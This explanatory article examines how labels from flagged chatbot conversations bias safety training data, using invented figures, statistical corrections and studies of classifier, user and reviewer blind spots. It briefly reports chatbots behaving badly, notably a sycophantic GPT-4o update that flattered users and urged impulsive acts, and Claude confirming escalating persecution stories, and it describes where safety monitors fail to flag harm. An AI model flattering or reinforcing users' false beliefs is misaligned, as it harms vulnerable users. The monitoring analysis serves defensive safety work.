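# Selective-labels bias in safety training data drawn from flagged chatbot conversations

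## How flagged conversations become safety training data

The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep training their models after release, partly on conversations that went wrong. Once a conversation is flagged as possibly harmful, a person or another model checks it, somebody writes the response the chatbot should have given, and the developer trains the model to respond that way. This process is subject to what statisticians call the selective labels problem, in which labels exist only for the cases that an earlier decision selected. A harmful conversation that is never flagged gets no label, so it cannot become training data.

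A *flag* is a mark that sends a conversation to safety review. A *flagger* is any software, user or employee that raises a flag. A *corrected response* is a safe reply that someone writes to replace a bad one, and it then becomes a training target.

### From a conversation to a training pair

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether cooked rice left out overnight is safe to eat, and the chatbot answers that thorough reheating makes it safe. This is bad advice, because bacteria in cooked rice can leave behind a toxin that survives reheating. The user happens to know this and flags the response as unsafe, which puts the conversation into a queue. A reviewer reads it, compares it with the developer's written policy and labels it harmful. A writer then supplies a corrected response, advising the user to throw the rice away because reheating does not remove the toxin, and to put leftovers in the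 fridge within an hour or two next time.

The training pair consists of the user's question as the input and the corrected response as the target. In a longer conversation, the input would also include the earlier messages.

The pair then enters fine-tuning. A chatbot's model has already learned, from a very large body of text, to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. The simplest kind, supervised fine-tuning, adjusts the model's parameters so that the target becomes more probable whenever the input comes up. For an input $x$ and a target $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training lowers the quantity

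$$\ell(x, y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the next token. The developer adds this up over all the pairs in the dataset and changes $\theta$ to bring the total down. A conversation without a pair contributes no term to the sum, so any improvement on conversations like it has to carry over from pairs about something else.

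The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early version of this process. Human trainers wrote example responses, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 to imitate them. Trainers also ranked several outputs for the same input from best to worst, so even a bad answer could be useful as the lower-ranked of two. A second model learned to predict those rankings, and OpenAI used its predictions as a reward in further training. To teach the model when to refuse, OpenAI drew its main dataset from real users' conversations, with their consent. Its moderation classifier, GPT-4 itself and human reviewers filtered the prompts and sorted them into content categories. OpenAI then added prompts from other sources, including some written by red teamers (testers who try to provoke failures) and some generated by models.

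Specialists or models may write the corrected responses. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors supported the company's work on mental health conversations, and that their tasks included writing ideal responses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used a model to produce training targets for GPT-5. OpenAI gave a reasoning model a user's prompt with the relevant safety policy attached, and recorded both its reasoning and its answer. It then removed the policy text and paired the original prompt with this record, so that the trained model would learn to apply the policy without seeing it. Before training, a model judge, which is a language model that grades conversations against a written policy, filtered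 out unsafe answers.

A corrected response doesn't have to be a refusal. Yuan and colleagues trained the model to choose among answering in full, giving general guidance without operational detail, and declining with a short reason and some alternatives. The rice question calls for a full answer that differs from the original one.

### Classifiers, user reports and reviewers

Most flags in a large service come from classifiers. A classifier scores a message or a whole conversation for some kind of harm, and the system raises a flag when the score passes a threshold. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the company's classifiers as versions of Claude prompted or fine-tuned to detect particular policy violations. Several can run at once, each detecting a different kind of harm, and together they have to process trillions of tokens. According to OpenAI's *Helping people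 when they need it most* (2025), when ChatGPT's safeguards let through content they should have blocked, the usual cause was a classifier that underrated the content's severity. Lowering the threshold catches more of these cases but also flags more harmless content.

User reports, by contrast, come from someone who was in the conversation. According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, a user can click "Bad response" and then choose "Offensive / Unsafe" as the reason. Specially trained reviewers receive the report along with the conversation, and Google uses this material to detect and avoid unsafe responses later. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a thumbs up or thumbs down is enough to let the company train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training in general. But users only file a report if they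 notice that something is wrong and bother to click.

Reviewers mostly label conversations that a classifier or a user has already flagged. For example, when OpenAI's systems detect a plan to harm other people, the conversation goes to a small trained team. Reviewers can also flag conversations themselves while reading for another purpose. Someone rating general quality, for instance, may come across a harmful conversation and send it to safety review.

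In November 2024, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* described nearly the whole process of turning conversations into training data: trained reviewers judge whether responses are low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, evaluators suggest better ones, and the results go into a dataset from which the models learn. But Google picks the conversations for this review at random, so a harmful one can be reviewed even if no classifier or user noticed the harm.

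Some flags lead to changes other than a corrected response. When its systems flag a problem, Anthropic may change the reward models it uses in training or adjust the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployed model receives with each conversation. According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company may also use conversations flagged for safety review to get better at detecting violations of its usage policy, including by training models for its Safeguards team. The same flagged conversations can therefore affect both what a chatbot says and what later classifiers detect.

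### Why developers start from flags

Harmful conversations are rare, so a reviewer who opened conversations at random would spend nearly all their time on harmless ones. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its moderation classifier. Only 0.04% of the user prompts the team sampled involved self-harm, so they used the current version of the classifier to help choose which samples people should label next. For rare categories, this found up to 22 times more undesired content than random sampling. The team was training a classifier, not a chatbot, but anyone collecting conversations in order to write corrected responses has the same reason to use a model to choose which ones to review.

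Review is also expensive, and reviewers who handle sensitive content need protection. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* lists OpenAI's measures for people who label such content: mandatory breaks, blurred or greyscale images, and, for workers employed through vendors, wellness surveys and support procedures. Some judgements need a clinician, and even clinicians disagree. OpenAI found that its experts reached the same verdict on a mental health response only 71 to 77% of the time, so one reading of a hard case may not settle it.

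### Prevalence, recall and precision in an invented week

Three numbers describe how well flagging works. *Prevalence* is the share of all conversations that are harmful. *Recall* is the share of harmful conversations that get flagged. *Precision* is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful.

This example uses invented figures for a service with 1,000,000 conversations a week, and assumes that reviewers read the whole queue and label each conversation correctly. A conversation is harmful if the chatbot gave a response that the developer's policy forbids. Half of the harm is overt, meaning that anyone who reads the response can see what is wrong with it. The other half is subtle, as in a hypothetical example from OpenAI in which a user cheerfully announces, after two nights without sleep, that they are invincible and can drive around the clock. A chatbot that responds with friendly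 curiosity may strengthen the belief, though no single sentence it writes looks dangerous.

| | All conversations | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Overt harm | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Subtle harm | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |
| Harmless | 998,000 | 1,550 | 996,450 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 2,500 | 997,500 |

Prevalence is 2,000 out of 1,000,000, or 0.2%. The review queue holds 2,500 conversations, of which 950 are harmful, so precision is 38%. Recall averages 47.5% (950 out of 2,000) across overt and subtle harm. The flaggers catch 90% of the overt harm and 5% of the subtle harm.

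Starting from flags makes review much more efficient. Reading every conversation would take 400 times as much work as reading the queue. A random sample of 2,500 conversations would be expected to contain about five harmful ones, compared with the 950 in the queue.

At a precision of 38%, most of what the reviewers read is harmless, even though the flaggers wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in 640, because harmless conversations are so much more common than harmful ones. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may pick out more healthy people than sick ones. The company accepts some false alarms to achieve useful recall. Real traffic also produces false alarms that a developer did not foresee. Anthropic ran a classifier for nuclear weapons content on a share of Claude's traffic, and it flagged some conversations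 that the company later judged benign. The harmless part of the queue can still be useful in training, because a model that sees only refusals may start to refuse too much. OpenAI rewarded GPT-4 for *not* refusing a set of prompts known to be safe.

At the end of the week, reviewers write a corrected response for each of the 950 harmful conversations in the queue, and the resulting 950 pairs go into fine-tuning. Nine hundred of them concern overt harm and 50 concern subtle harm, although the two kinds were equally common. The reviewers have no sign of the 1,050 *missed harms*, the harmful conversations that no flagger flagged. They would see the same 2,500 conversations and write the same 950 corrected responses whether the flaggers had missed 100 harmful conversations that week or 10,000. They can calculate precision from the queue, because it depends only on the labels they have just assigned.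 Recall and prevalence also depend on the "Not flagged" column, and in a real service nobody has read those conversations. Tests built from known failures do not supply the missing counts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) presents evaluations built around cases in which OpenAI's models were already falling short, and cautions that error rates on them do not represent average traffic.

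## Why labels from flagged conversations alone mislead

A judge finds out whether a defendant will come back to court only after granting bail. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses this case to show why it is hard to tell whether software would predict better than judges do. Outcomes are known only for the defendants judges chose to release, who are not a random sample of everyone who came before the court. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) traces the problem to the fact that the data come from the same decision system that people are trying to improve.

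Courts learn the outcomes only of defendants who looked safe. Flagging chatbot conversations leaves the opposite gap, because the developer gets labels only for conversations that looked dangerous.

### The queue compared with all traffic

Let $X$ be the text of a conversation, $Y$ its harm label (1 if harmful, 0 if not) and $S$ its flag (1 if flagged, 0 if not). In the fine-tuning formula above, $y$ stood for a target response; from here on it stands for harm. The developer has $X$ and $S$ on record for every conversation, but has $Y$ only where $S = 1$. The labelled data therefore follow the distribution $p(x, y \mid S=1)$, while the developer needs $p(x, y)$, the distribution over all traffic. Bayes' rule connects them:

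$$p(x, y \mid S=1) = p(x, y) \times \frac{P(S=1 \mid x, y)}{P(S=1)}.$$

The fraction on the right is the distortion. It is large for conversations the flaggers usually catch, small for those they usually miss, and zero for those they never catch.

In the invented week, the flaggers mark 0.25% of all conversations. They mark 90% of the overt harm, which makes it 360 times as common in the queue as in traffic. They mark only 5% of the subtle harm, which makes it 20 times as common. As a result, overt harm makes up 94.7% of the labelled harms (900 out of 950) but only half of all harms. About 90% of the 1,050 missed harms are subtle. A team that set its priorities by reading the queue would work almost entirely on overt harm, and most of the harm it left untouched would be subtle.

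Labels from flagged conversations can mislead in two ways. The queue can contain an unrepresentative mix of texts, and the harm rate for any given text can differ between flagged and unflagged conversations. Whether a statistical correction works depends on which of these problems has occurred, which in turn depends on how conversations were flagged.

### Weighting by the chance of a flag

Suppose that a system raises flags partly by chance, with a probability that rises with a classifier's score but never falls to zero. The flag then depends on the text and on luck. Flagged and unflagged conversations with the same text have the same harm rate, so only the mix of texts is wrong, and the developer can repair it by giving each flagged conversation a weight of

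$$w(x) = \frac{1}{P(S=1 \mid x)}.$$

A conversation with a one-in-twenty chance of a flag counts as twenty conversations, because on average nineteen others like it went unflagged.

Suppose that in the invented week every overtly harmful text had a 90% chance of being flagged and every subtly harmful text a 5% chance. The 900 overt cases get a weight of about 1.11 each and the 50 subtle cases a weight of 20 each, so each group's weights add up to 1,000, the actual number of harmful texts of that kind. In fine-tuning, the developer would multiply each pair's term in the loss by its weight, so the 50 subtle pairs would count as much in total as the 900 overt ones.

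The weights don't require any new harm labels. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) points out that a model that predicts the earlier decision avoids the selective-labels problem, because that decision is recorded for every case. A chatbot developer can likewise estimate $P(S=1 \mid x)$ from the full log of flagged and unflagged texts.

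The method needs two conditions. The first is *overlap*: every kind of conversation has some chance of getting a label, so $P(S=1 \mid x) > 0$ for every $x$. The second is that the flag carries no further information about harm once the text is known, so $P(Y=1 \mid x, S=1) = P(Y=1 \mid x)$. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) uses the same two conditions, with a strict form of overlap, to get a single answer from selectively labelled data by inverse weighting.

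Strict overlap keeps the chance of a label away from zero, which matters in practice because weighted estimates become unreliable when that chance is very small. If a type of harm occurs 1,000 times a week and has a 0.1% chance of being flagged, the queue would contain one case a week on average, with a weight of 1,000, and in more than a third of weeks it would contain none. The weighted estimate would be right on average over many weeks but close to useless in any single week.

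### Fixed thresholds

Classifiers seldom flag conversations at random. A classifier with a fixed threshold flags every text that scores above it and none that score below it, so the probability of a flag is either 1 or 0. Inverse-probability weighting divides one by that probability. Every conversation above the threshold therefore gets a weight of 1, which leaves the data unchanged. Below the threshold the weight would be one divided by zero, and there are no labelled conversations to weight anyway.

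De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that this failure of overlap is normal under selective labels, because the people who decide which cases get a label base that decision on their prediction of the label. The cases they find easiest to predict can drop out of the data. In New Hampshire, for example, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so records of released defendants may include no one arrested for murder. A model trained on those records will still produce a risk score for a murder defendant, but by extrapolating from people accused of other crimes.

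A threshold also undermines the calculation above. The 5% flag rate for subtle harm is an average, and it could come from a classifier that always catches one kind of subtle harm and never catches the rest. For example, all 50 flagged cases might involve users who mention that they haven't slept, while the 950 missed ones involve users whom the chatbot encourages to cut off their friends. Giving the 50 cases a weight of 20 produces the correct total of 1,000, but it only makes the cases with sleepless users count twenty times as much and still gives the model no examples of the other kind. Lowering the threshold brings in more conversations, but overlap still fails because those below the new threshold have no chance of being flagged.

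Selecting conversations by a threshold on their text doesn't bias the harm rate measured above that threshold. The same problem arises in medicine when only some patients get a definitive test. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that a test's predictive values stay unbiased if the test result alone determines who gets the definitive test. The predictive value of a positive result is the same as precision, so the invented week's figure of 38% is still correct.

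### Flags that depend on more than the text

Some flags depend on information outside the text. A flagging system may use earlier conversations on the same account, and a user report depends on how the user felt about the answer. Among conversations with the same text, the harm rate can therefore differ between those that were flagged and those that weren't.

This problem can arise only if identical texts can get different labels, either because reviewers make mistakes or because the policy depends on more than the text, such as who is asking. Suppose 200 of the week's conversations have practically the same text, in which a user asks for a five-day fasting plan and gets one. The policy allows this for most adults but forbids it for users who have disclosed an eating disorder in an earlier conversation, as 20 of the 200 have. The flagging system reads account history and flags 16 of those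 20, along with 4 of the other 180.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Harm rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| Not flagged | 4 | 176 | 2.2% |
| All | 20 | 180 | 10% |

Overlap holds here because this text has a one-in-ten chance of a flag. Weighting by the text alone gives each flagged conversation a weight of 10, which leads to an estimate of 160 harmful conversations when there are 20. A chatbot trained on these labels would learn that the request is usually dangerous and might refuse the 180 people it could safely answer. If the developer also uses account history to calculate the weights, the 16 flagged harmful conversations each get a weight of 1.25, and the estimate is 20.

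Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found what looks like the same effect in hospital data. They fine-tuned three models to predict from electrocardiograms (ECGs) which patients would need a blocked artery opened or bypassed. Only patients whom doctors had sent for catheterisation, an invasive examination of the arteries, had the label. They measured each model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Among catheterised patients, the three models had AUCs between 0.740 and 0.770. Among patients who had no such testing, their AUCs for predicting serious cardiac events over the next 30 days were between 0.381 and 0.478, which means that patients who went on to have an event tended to get lower risk scores than those who did not.

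Schubert and colleagues' explanation is that doctors rarely catheterise someone with a normal-looking ECG unless something else, such as the symptoms or a blood test, is alarming. Among tested patients, such an ECG is therefore associated with disease that an ECG can't show, and the model learns to treat a normal-looking ECG as a warning sign. The tested and untested groups also had different outcome measures, which could explain part of the drop. But the team's models trained on forms of heart attack with clearer ECG signs scored 0.680 to 0.709 on the same 30-day events in the same untested patients, so those events were predictable from an ECG. In a simulation, weighting by the ECG signal alone did not prevent the reversal, but weighting by the true chance of testing, which took account of the information hidden from the model, restored a positive relationship.

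In a chat service, the counterpart of a normal-looking ECG is a bland text that reaches the review queue only because something about the account was worrying, so the queue can make bland texts look riskier than they are. A user's mood can cause the opposite error. A user in a manic state may be delighted with a chatbot that cheers them on and have no reason to report it, so the reported conversations would make that kind of reply look safer than it is.

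Some outside influences on which conversations get flagged don't bias the labels. Of two users who get the same bad answer, one may have time to report it and the other may not. Spare time is unrelated to whether the answer was harmful, so it affects flagging more or less at random. It also helps by giving some conversations below the classifier's threshold a chance of being labeled.

It is hard to know which kind of influence is at work. A developer can check overlap by looking in the log for regions of text where flags never occur, but there is no similar check for hidden influences. Andrews and Oster (2017), in *Weighting for External Validity*, note that reweighting solves the problem when a sample and its population differ only in things the researcher has observed, and that in many cases they also differ in things the researcher hasn't. Bareinboim and Pearl (2012), in *Controlling Selection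 Bias in Causal Inference*, warn that selection bias can hardly be detected in either experimental or observational studies. A developer who suspects that an account's history matters can add it to $X$ because it is on file, but can't do the same with the user's mood, which nobody records.

### How much flags alone reveal about prevalence

Suppose the developer makes no assumption about how flags come about. Prevalence is a weighted average over the two groups:

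$$P(Y=1) = P(Y=1 \mid S=1)\,P(S=1) + P(Y=1 \mid S=0)\,P(S=0).$$

In the invented week, three of the four quantities on the right are known. Precision is 38%, the flagged share is 0.25% and the unflagged share is 99.75%. The harm rate among unflagged conversations, which I'll write as $\lambda$, is missing, so

$$P(Y=1) = 0.00095 + 0.9975\,\lambda.$$

Liu and colleagues show that without restrictions on the selection process, every value of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 fits the observed data equally well. Their approach to missing data goes back to work by the economist Charles Manski in 1989. Prevalence could be anywhere from 0.095%, if no unflagged conversation is harmful, to 99.845%, if all of them are. The true figure of 0.2% is near the bottom of that range, but no one could tell that from the queue alone. Recall could likewise be anything from about 0.1% to 100%.

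The distance between these bounds is exactly the share of conversations that nobody has labelled. Unlike a margin of error, it does not shrink with more data of the same kind, such as a second week from the same flaggers. Doubling the length of the review queue would narrow it by only a quarter of a percentage point.

Nobody believes that 99.845% of conversations are harmful, but a developer needs something other than the flags to rule this out, such as experience with the product or a belief that the flaggers do better than chance. Even if that belief is right, and unflagged conversations are harmful at most as often as flagged ones, the range remains wide, because $\lambda$ could be as high as 38% and prevalence could be anywhere from 0.095% to 38%.

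### Dropping unflagged conversations or treating them as safe

The simplest way for a developer to handle the 997,500 unlabeled conversations is to leave them out of safety training. The model then gets 18 corrections of overt harm for every correction of subtle harm, and it may get none that resemble some of the missed harms. Leaving the conversations out creates gaps in the training data but adds nothing false to it.

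A developer could instead treat unflagged conversations as safe and train on the chatbot's original responses. These examples of ordinary helpfulness can keep the model from refusing too much. But 1,050 of the 997,500 unflagged conversations are harmful, so a random draw of 10,000 would include about 10 or 11 harmful responses that the flaggers missed, and the developer would be training the model to repeat those mistakes.

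The bad targets, one in a thousand, are concentrated in the kind of harm with the fewest corrections. They might be negligible if they were spread evenly over all kinds of harm. After about 52,500 unflagged conversations, the training data would contain 50 subtly harmful targets and 50 corrections for subtle harm. If the developer used all the unflagged conversations, there would be 950 such targets for the same 50 corrections, or 19 to 1. For overt harm, corrections would still outnumber harmful targets by 9 to 1. The same dataset would push the model away from overt harm and towards subtle harm, though the effect would also depend on how the developer weights flagged and unflagged conversations.

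A similar error occurs when a developer trains a classifier and enters every unflagged conversation as a harmless example. The classifier then learns the chance that a conversation is both harmful and flagged:

$$P(Y=1, S=1 \mid x) = P(Y=1 \mid x, S=1)\,P(S=1 \mid x).$$

If a harmful text has a 5% chance of being flagged, a model that fits these labels perfectly would assign it a 5% probability of being harmful. Of the week's 2,000 harmful conversations, 1,050 would be labeled "harmless" in the training data.

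Treating an unselected case as safe can be defensible when the people who select cases are confident in passing it over. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The county could see whether a child ended up in care only if a worker had opened an investigation. The team proposed that when the chance of workers investigating was below 5%, a model should follow their judgement and treat the child as not at risk. In a test on data with partly simulated labels, a model trained only on the observed outcomes did poorly on the calls that workers confidently turned away, and adding the workers' judgements fixed this. With the real labels, overall performance barely changed, probably because workers turned away few calls with that much confidence.

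The method assumes that when experts agree consistently, they are right. The simulated labels made this true by design, so the experiment shows how useful the assumption is when it holds, but not how often that happens. De-Arteaga and colleagues left cases where experts share a misconception for later work. The assumption is much harder to defend for chatbot flags. A call worker has considered a report before turning it away, but usually nobody has read an unflagged conversation. And a classifier with a fixed threshold gives the same text the same label every time, right or wrong, so its consistency is not evidence of expertise.

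For a developer who wants safe examples, the advantage of the 1,550 harmless conversations in the queue is that a reviewer has checked them. They are not typical of ordinary traffic, though, because something about them caused them to be flagged.

### Verification bias in medicine

Medical researchers encountered this problem decades before machine learning researchers did. The people who get a definitive test for an illness are mainly those whose screening test suggested they had it. If researchers evaluate the screening test using only these patients, they get a distorted estimate of its accuracy. This distortion is called *verification bias*, and Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for it in 1983.

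Cronin and Vickers (2008) work through a hypothetical cancer screening programme with 500 patients in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Imaging looks abnormal in 100 patients, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Among the 400 with normal imaging, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. Counting only patients who had a biopsy, imaging caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity (recall) of 91%. The Begg and Greenes method applies the cancer rate among biopsied patients in each group to the whole group, which gives about 67 cancers among the 100 patients with abnormal imaging and 50 among the 400 with normal imaging. By this estimate, imaging caught about 67 of 117 cancers, a sensitivity of 57%.

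This is the same weighting as before, where each biopsied patient represents others with the same scan result. It works only if the scan result alone influenced who had a biopsy, and only because 40 people with normal scans had one. Reviewers who read only flagged conversations have no equivalent of those 40 people. They know only about the harms that flaggers caught, so a naive calculation of recall gives 950 out of 950, or 100%, when the flaggers actually catch 47.5%.

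A few checks outside the flagged group aren't enough either. In Cronin and Vickers's example, the corrected sensitivity would be 77% if two of those 40 biopsies found cancer, 87% if one did, and 100% if none did. The rarer the missed cases, the more people need to be checked. The calculation for chatbots is part of designing a random audit.

Researchers studying medical tests have often overlooked verification bias, even though it was known in their field. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, Greenes and Begg reviewed 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 and found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of them. A later review found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

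### An unread conversation can still be read

Bail, medicine and chat differ in what it would take to fill in the missing labels. A detained defendant's behaviour on release never took place, so it can't be observed. Much of the research on bail concerns ways to work around this, such as comparing judges who release different shares of defendants. An untested patient either has the disease or doesn't, but finding out may be difficult. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* notes that some definitive tests are so invasive or expensive that giving them to everyone would be impractical or unethical.

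A reviewer can still label an unflagged conversation while the developer stores it and has permission to read it. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes tasks where the decision affects the outcome, as when a judge's bail ruling determines whether a re-arrest can occur, from tasks where the outcome is independent of the decision, as when people rate the toxicity of an existing comment. The paper uses the term "selective labels" only for the first type. By that stricter usage, stored chats present a sampling problem, and the developer can get the missing labels by paying for review. Reviewing all 997,500 unflagged conversations would cost far too much, but the developer can label a random sample of them to estimate $\lambda$, which can't be estimated from the queue.

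The exception is a conversation that the flag itself cut short. Some classifiers run during the chat, and a flag may block the response or end the session. The developer is then in the judge's position, and this time the missing outcomes are in the flagged group. A reviewer can see that the user asked something alarming, but not whether the chatbot would have handled it well or what the user meant to do next. The developer can run the user's last message through the same model offline to see how it would have replied, but no later review can show what the user would have written next.

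## Finding out which harms each flagger misses

Classifiers, users and reviewers each tend to miss particular kinds of harm. A developer who knows which kinds each one misses can tell which unflagged conversations are most worth reading.

### Classifiers

A classifier learns from examples that somebody has already labelled, so it works best on harm that resembles them, largely in having explicit wording. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven safety monitors and found that each was more likely to catch a harmful request that the chatbot's model refuses than one it answers. On the least explicit wording, the four text classifiers caught refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones.

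This is the opposite of what training data needs. Flagging a refused request adds little because it usually needs no corrected response, while every harmful answer that goes unflagged is a lost training pair. The text classifiers in Karne's tests read only the request. A classifier that also reads the answer has more information, but it can still miss many harmful answers. *SingGuard* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, an open classifier from Meta, on two multilingual sets of chatbot responses, and it caught 57% and 64% of the harmful ones.

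When classifying requests alone, Llama Guard 3 caught 58% of the unsafe ones in one multilingual set and 29% in another. *SingGuard* attributes results like these to several classifiers flagging too little in languages other than English. Yet about 95% of Llama Guard 3's flags on those requests were correct, so a developer who looked only at the review queue would see high precision and none of the unsafe requests it missed.

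Training data are a likely reason that flaggers miss harms in languages other than English. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), newer classifiers cover as many as 119 languages, but their multilingual data rely substantially on machine translation of English examples. Translation carries over the harms that English speakers wrote about, but not the slang that speakers of another language use among themselves or the harms that are mostly local to them.

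Some harm builds up over many turns, so it has no telltale wording in any language. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), a study of chat between players on a gaming platform, gives the example of grooming, where the same message can be harmless or unsafe depending on the surrounding conversation. The researchers therefore labelled stretches of 50 lines instead of single messages. In a harmful chatbot conversation, every message may even be kind. Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) describe in *Do You Feel Comfortable?* how repeated emotional reinforcement can gradually deepen a user's distress without any toxic language for a filter to detect.

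Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found this pattern in real traffic. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. They grouped the conversations that risked distorting beliefs, and in most groups the problem got worse as the chat went on. In one group, users began with a suspicion and Claude confirmed ever larger stories of persecution over 30 to 50 exchanges or more. A classifier that scores one message at a time would have only one small step of this escalation to judge.

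Reading the whole conversation helps, but the warning signs of harm may be in a different one. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes cases in which a user shows signs of harmful intent in one chat and makes an ordinary-looking request in a later one. OpenAI now has a model write short notes on serious safety concerns, keeps them for a limited time, and gives them to ChatGPT when they become relevant. In tests designed around hard cases like these, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Those figures measure ChatGPT's answers, but a classifier that can't see the earlier chat lacks the same evidence.

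### Users

Users don't report harm they enjoy, don't notice or asked for. Someone who wants help with a scam and gets it has no reason to report the chat, and the victim never sees it.

Sharma and colleagues graded more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than average, as did those where the text suggested that a user had adopted a false belief. Ratings fell well below average only where users had taken an action or made a judgement that didn't fit their own values, and those conversations often contained expressions of regret. A thumbs down can therefore lead a reviewer to a user who regrets sending a message Claude drafted, but is unlikely to lead to one who now believes that the neighbours are spying on them. The ratings applied to whole conversations, so they don't show which response a user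 liked, but a harm that users noticed and disliked should have lowered them.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, shows what can happen when a developer takes approval as a sign that nothing is wrong. The updated model was markedly sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The small number of users who tried the model before launch seemed to like it. In its first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

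OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday, early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, had shown that the model was misbehaving, and on Monday the company started to restore the old version. OpenAI doesn't say why user feedback helped after launch and not before, but scale may be part of the reason. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so if only one in 10,000 had complained, there would have been 50,000 complaints. At the same rate, a small test could have produced none, and the average rating would still have looked good.

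For someone running a flagging pipeline, a thumbs down is worth reading, but a thumbs up is no reason to skip a conversation.

### Reviewers

Before each launch, experienced OpenAI staff spend time talking to the new model, and this time a few of them reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly wrong. But this testing didn't explicitly cover sycophancy, and some of the testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI also had no pre-launch evaluation that tracked sycophancy. The company weighed the testers' vague unease against good test results and positive user ratings, and launched the model.

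OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it, but the review didn't cover it. Reviewers of flagged conversations face the same difficulty if they see a harm that isn't on their form's fixed list. *Calling the Bluff* (2026), which presents a classifier with five harm categories, acknowledges that such a scheme compresses overlapping or culturally specific harms, and that the classifier's outputs are valid only relative to the scheme.

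This limitation also applies outside the review queue. The invented week's total of 2,000 harmful conversations counts only harms that the developer's policy covers, and reading all 1,000,000 conversations with the same form would not reveal any others. A simple remedy is to let reviewers mark a conversation as worrying when no category fits and write down why. Someone then has to read those notes and decide whether the policy needs a new category.

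### Comparing concern with flags

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a way to search traffic without naming a harm in advance. Anthropic's *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, December 2024) describes a tool that has Claude summarise each conversation, for example by the task the user wanted done. Software turns the summaries into lists of numbers, placing similar summaries close together, and sorts them into groups. Claude then writes a title and description for each group. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so at the same rate the million conversations in the invented week would cost about $490.

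To look for weak spots in Anthropic's safety classifiers, the team took a random sample of conversations and had a version of Claude give each one a *concern score* from 1 to 5. For each group of conversations, they compared the average score with the share the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the groups where they disagreed were the useful ones for finding weak spots.

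Some groups had many flags but low concern. The classifiers often flagged people asking for advice on their own CVs, probably because CVs are full of personal details and Anthropic forbids using Claude to track people. They also flagged programming questions that touched on security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Other groups had high concern but too few flags. The classifiers often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked Claude to translate it. They flagged 60% of conversations in a group about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

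A group with high concern and few flags may include conversations that aren't missed harms in the sense used here. Tamkin and colleagues point out that Claude may have refused a request that the classifiers failed to flag. A reviewer has to check what the chatbot said before anyone writes a corrected response.

Grouping can also expose harm that no single conversation contains. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, so a reviewer reading them one by one would have passed them all. The team found a coordinated operation by looking at the conversations together.

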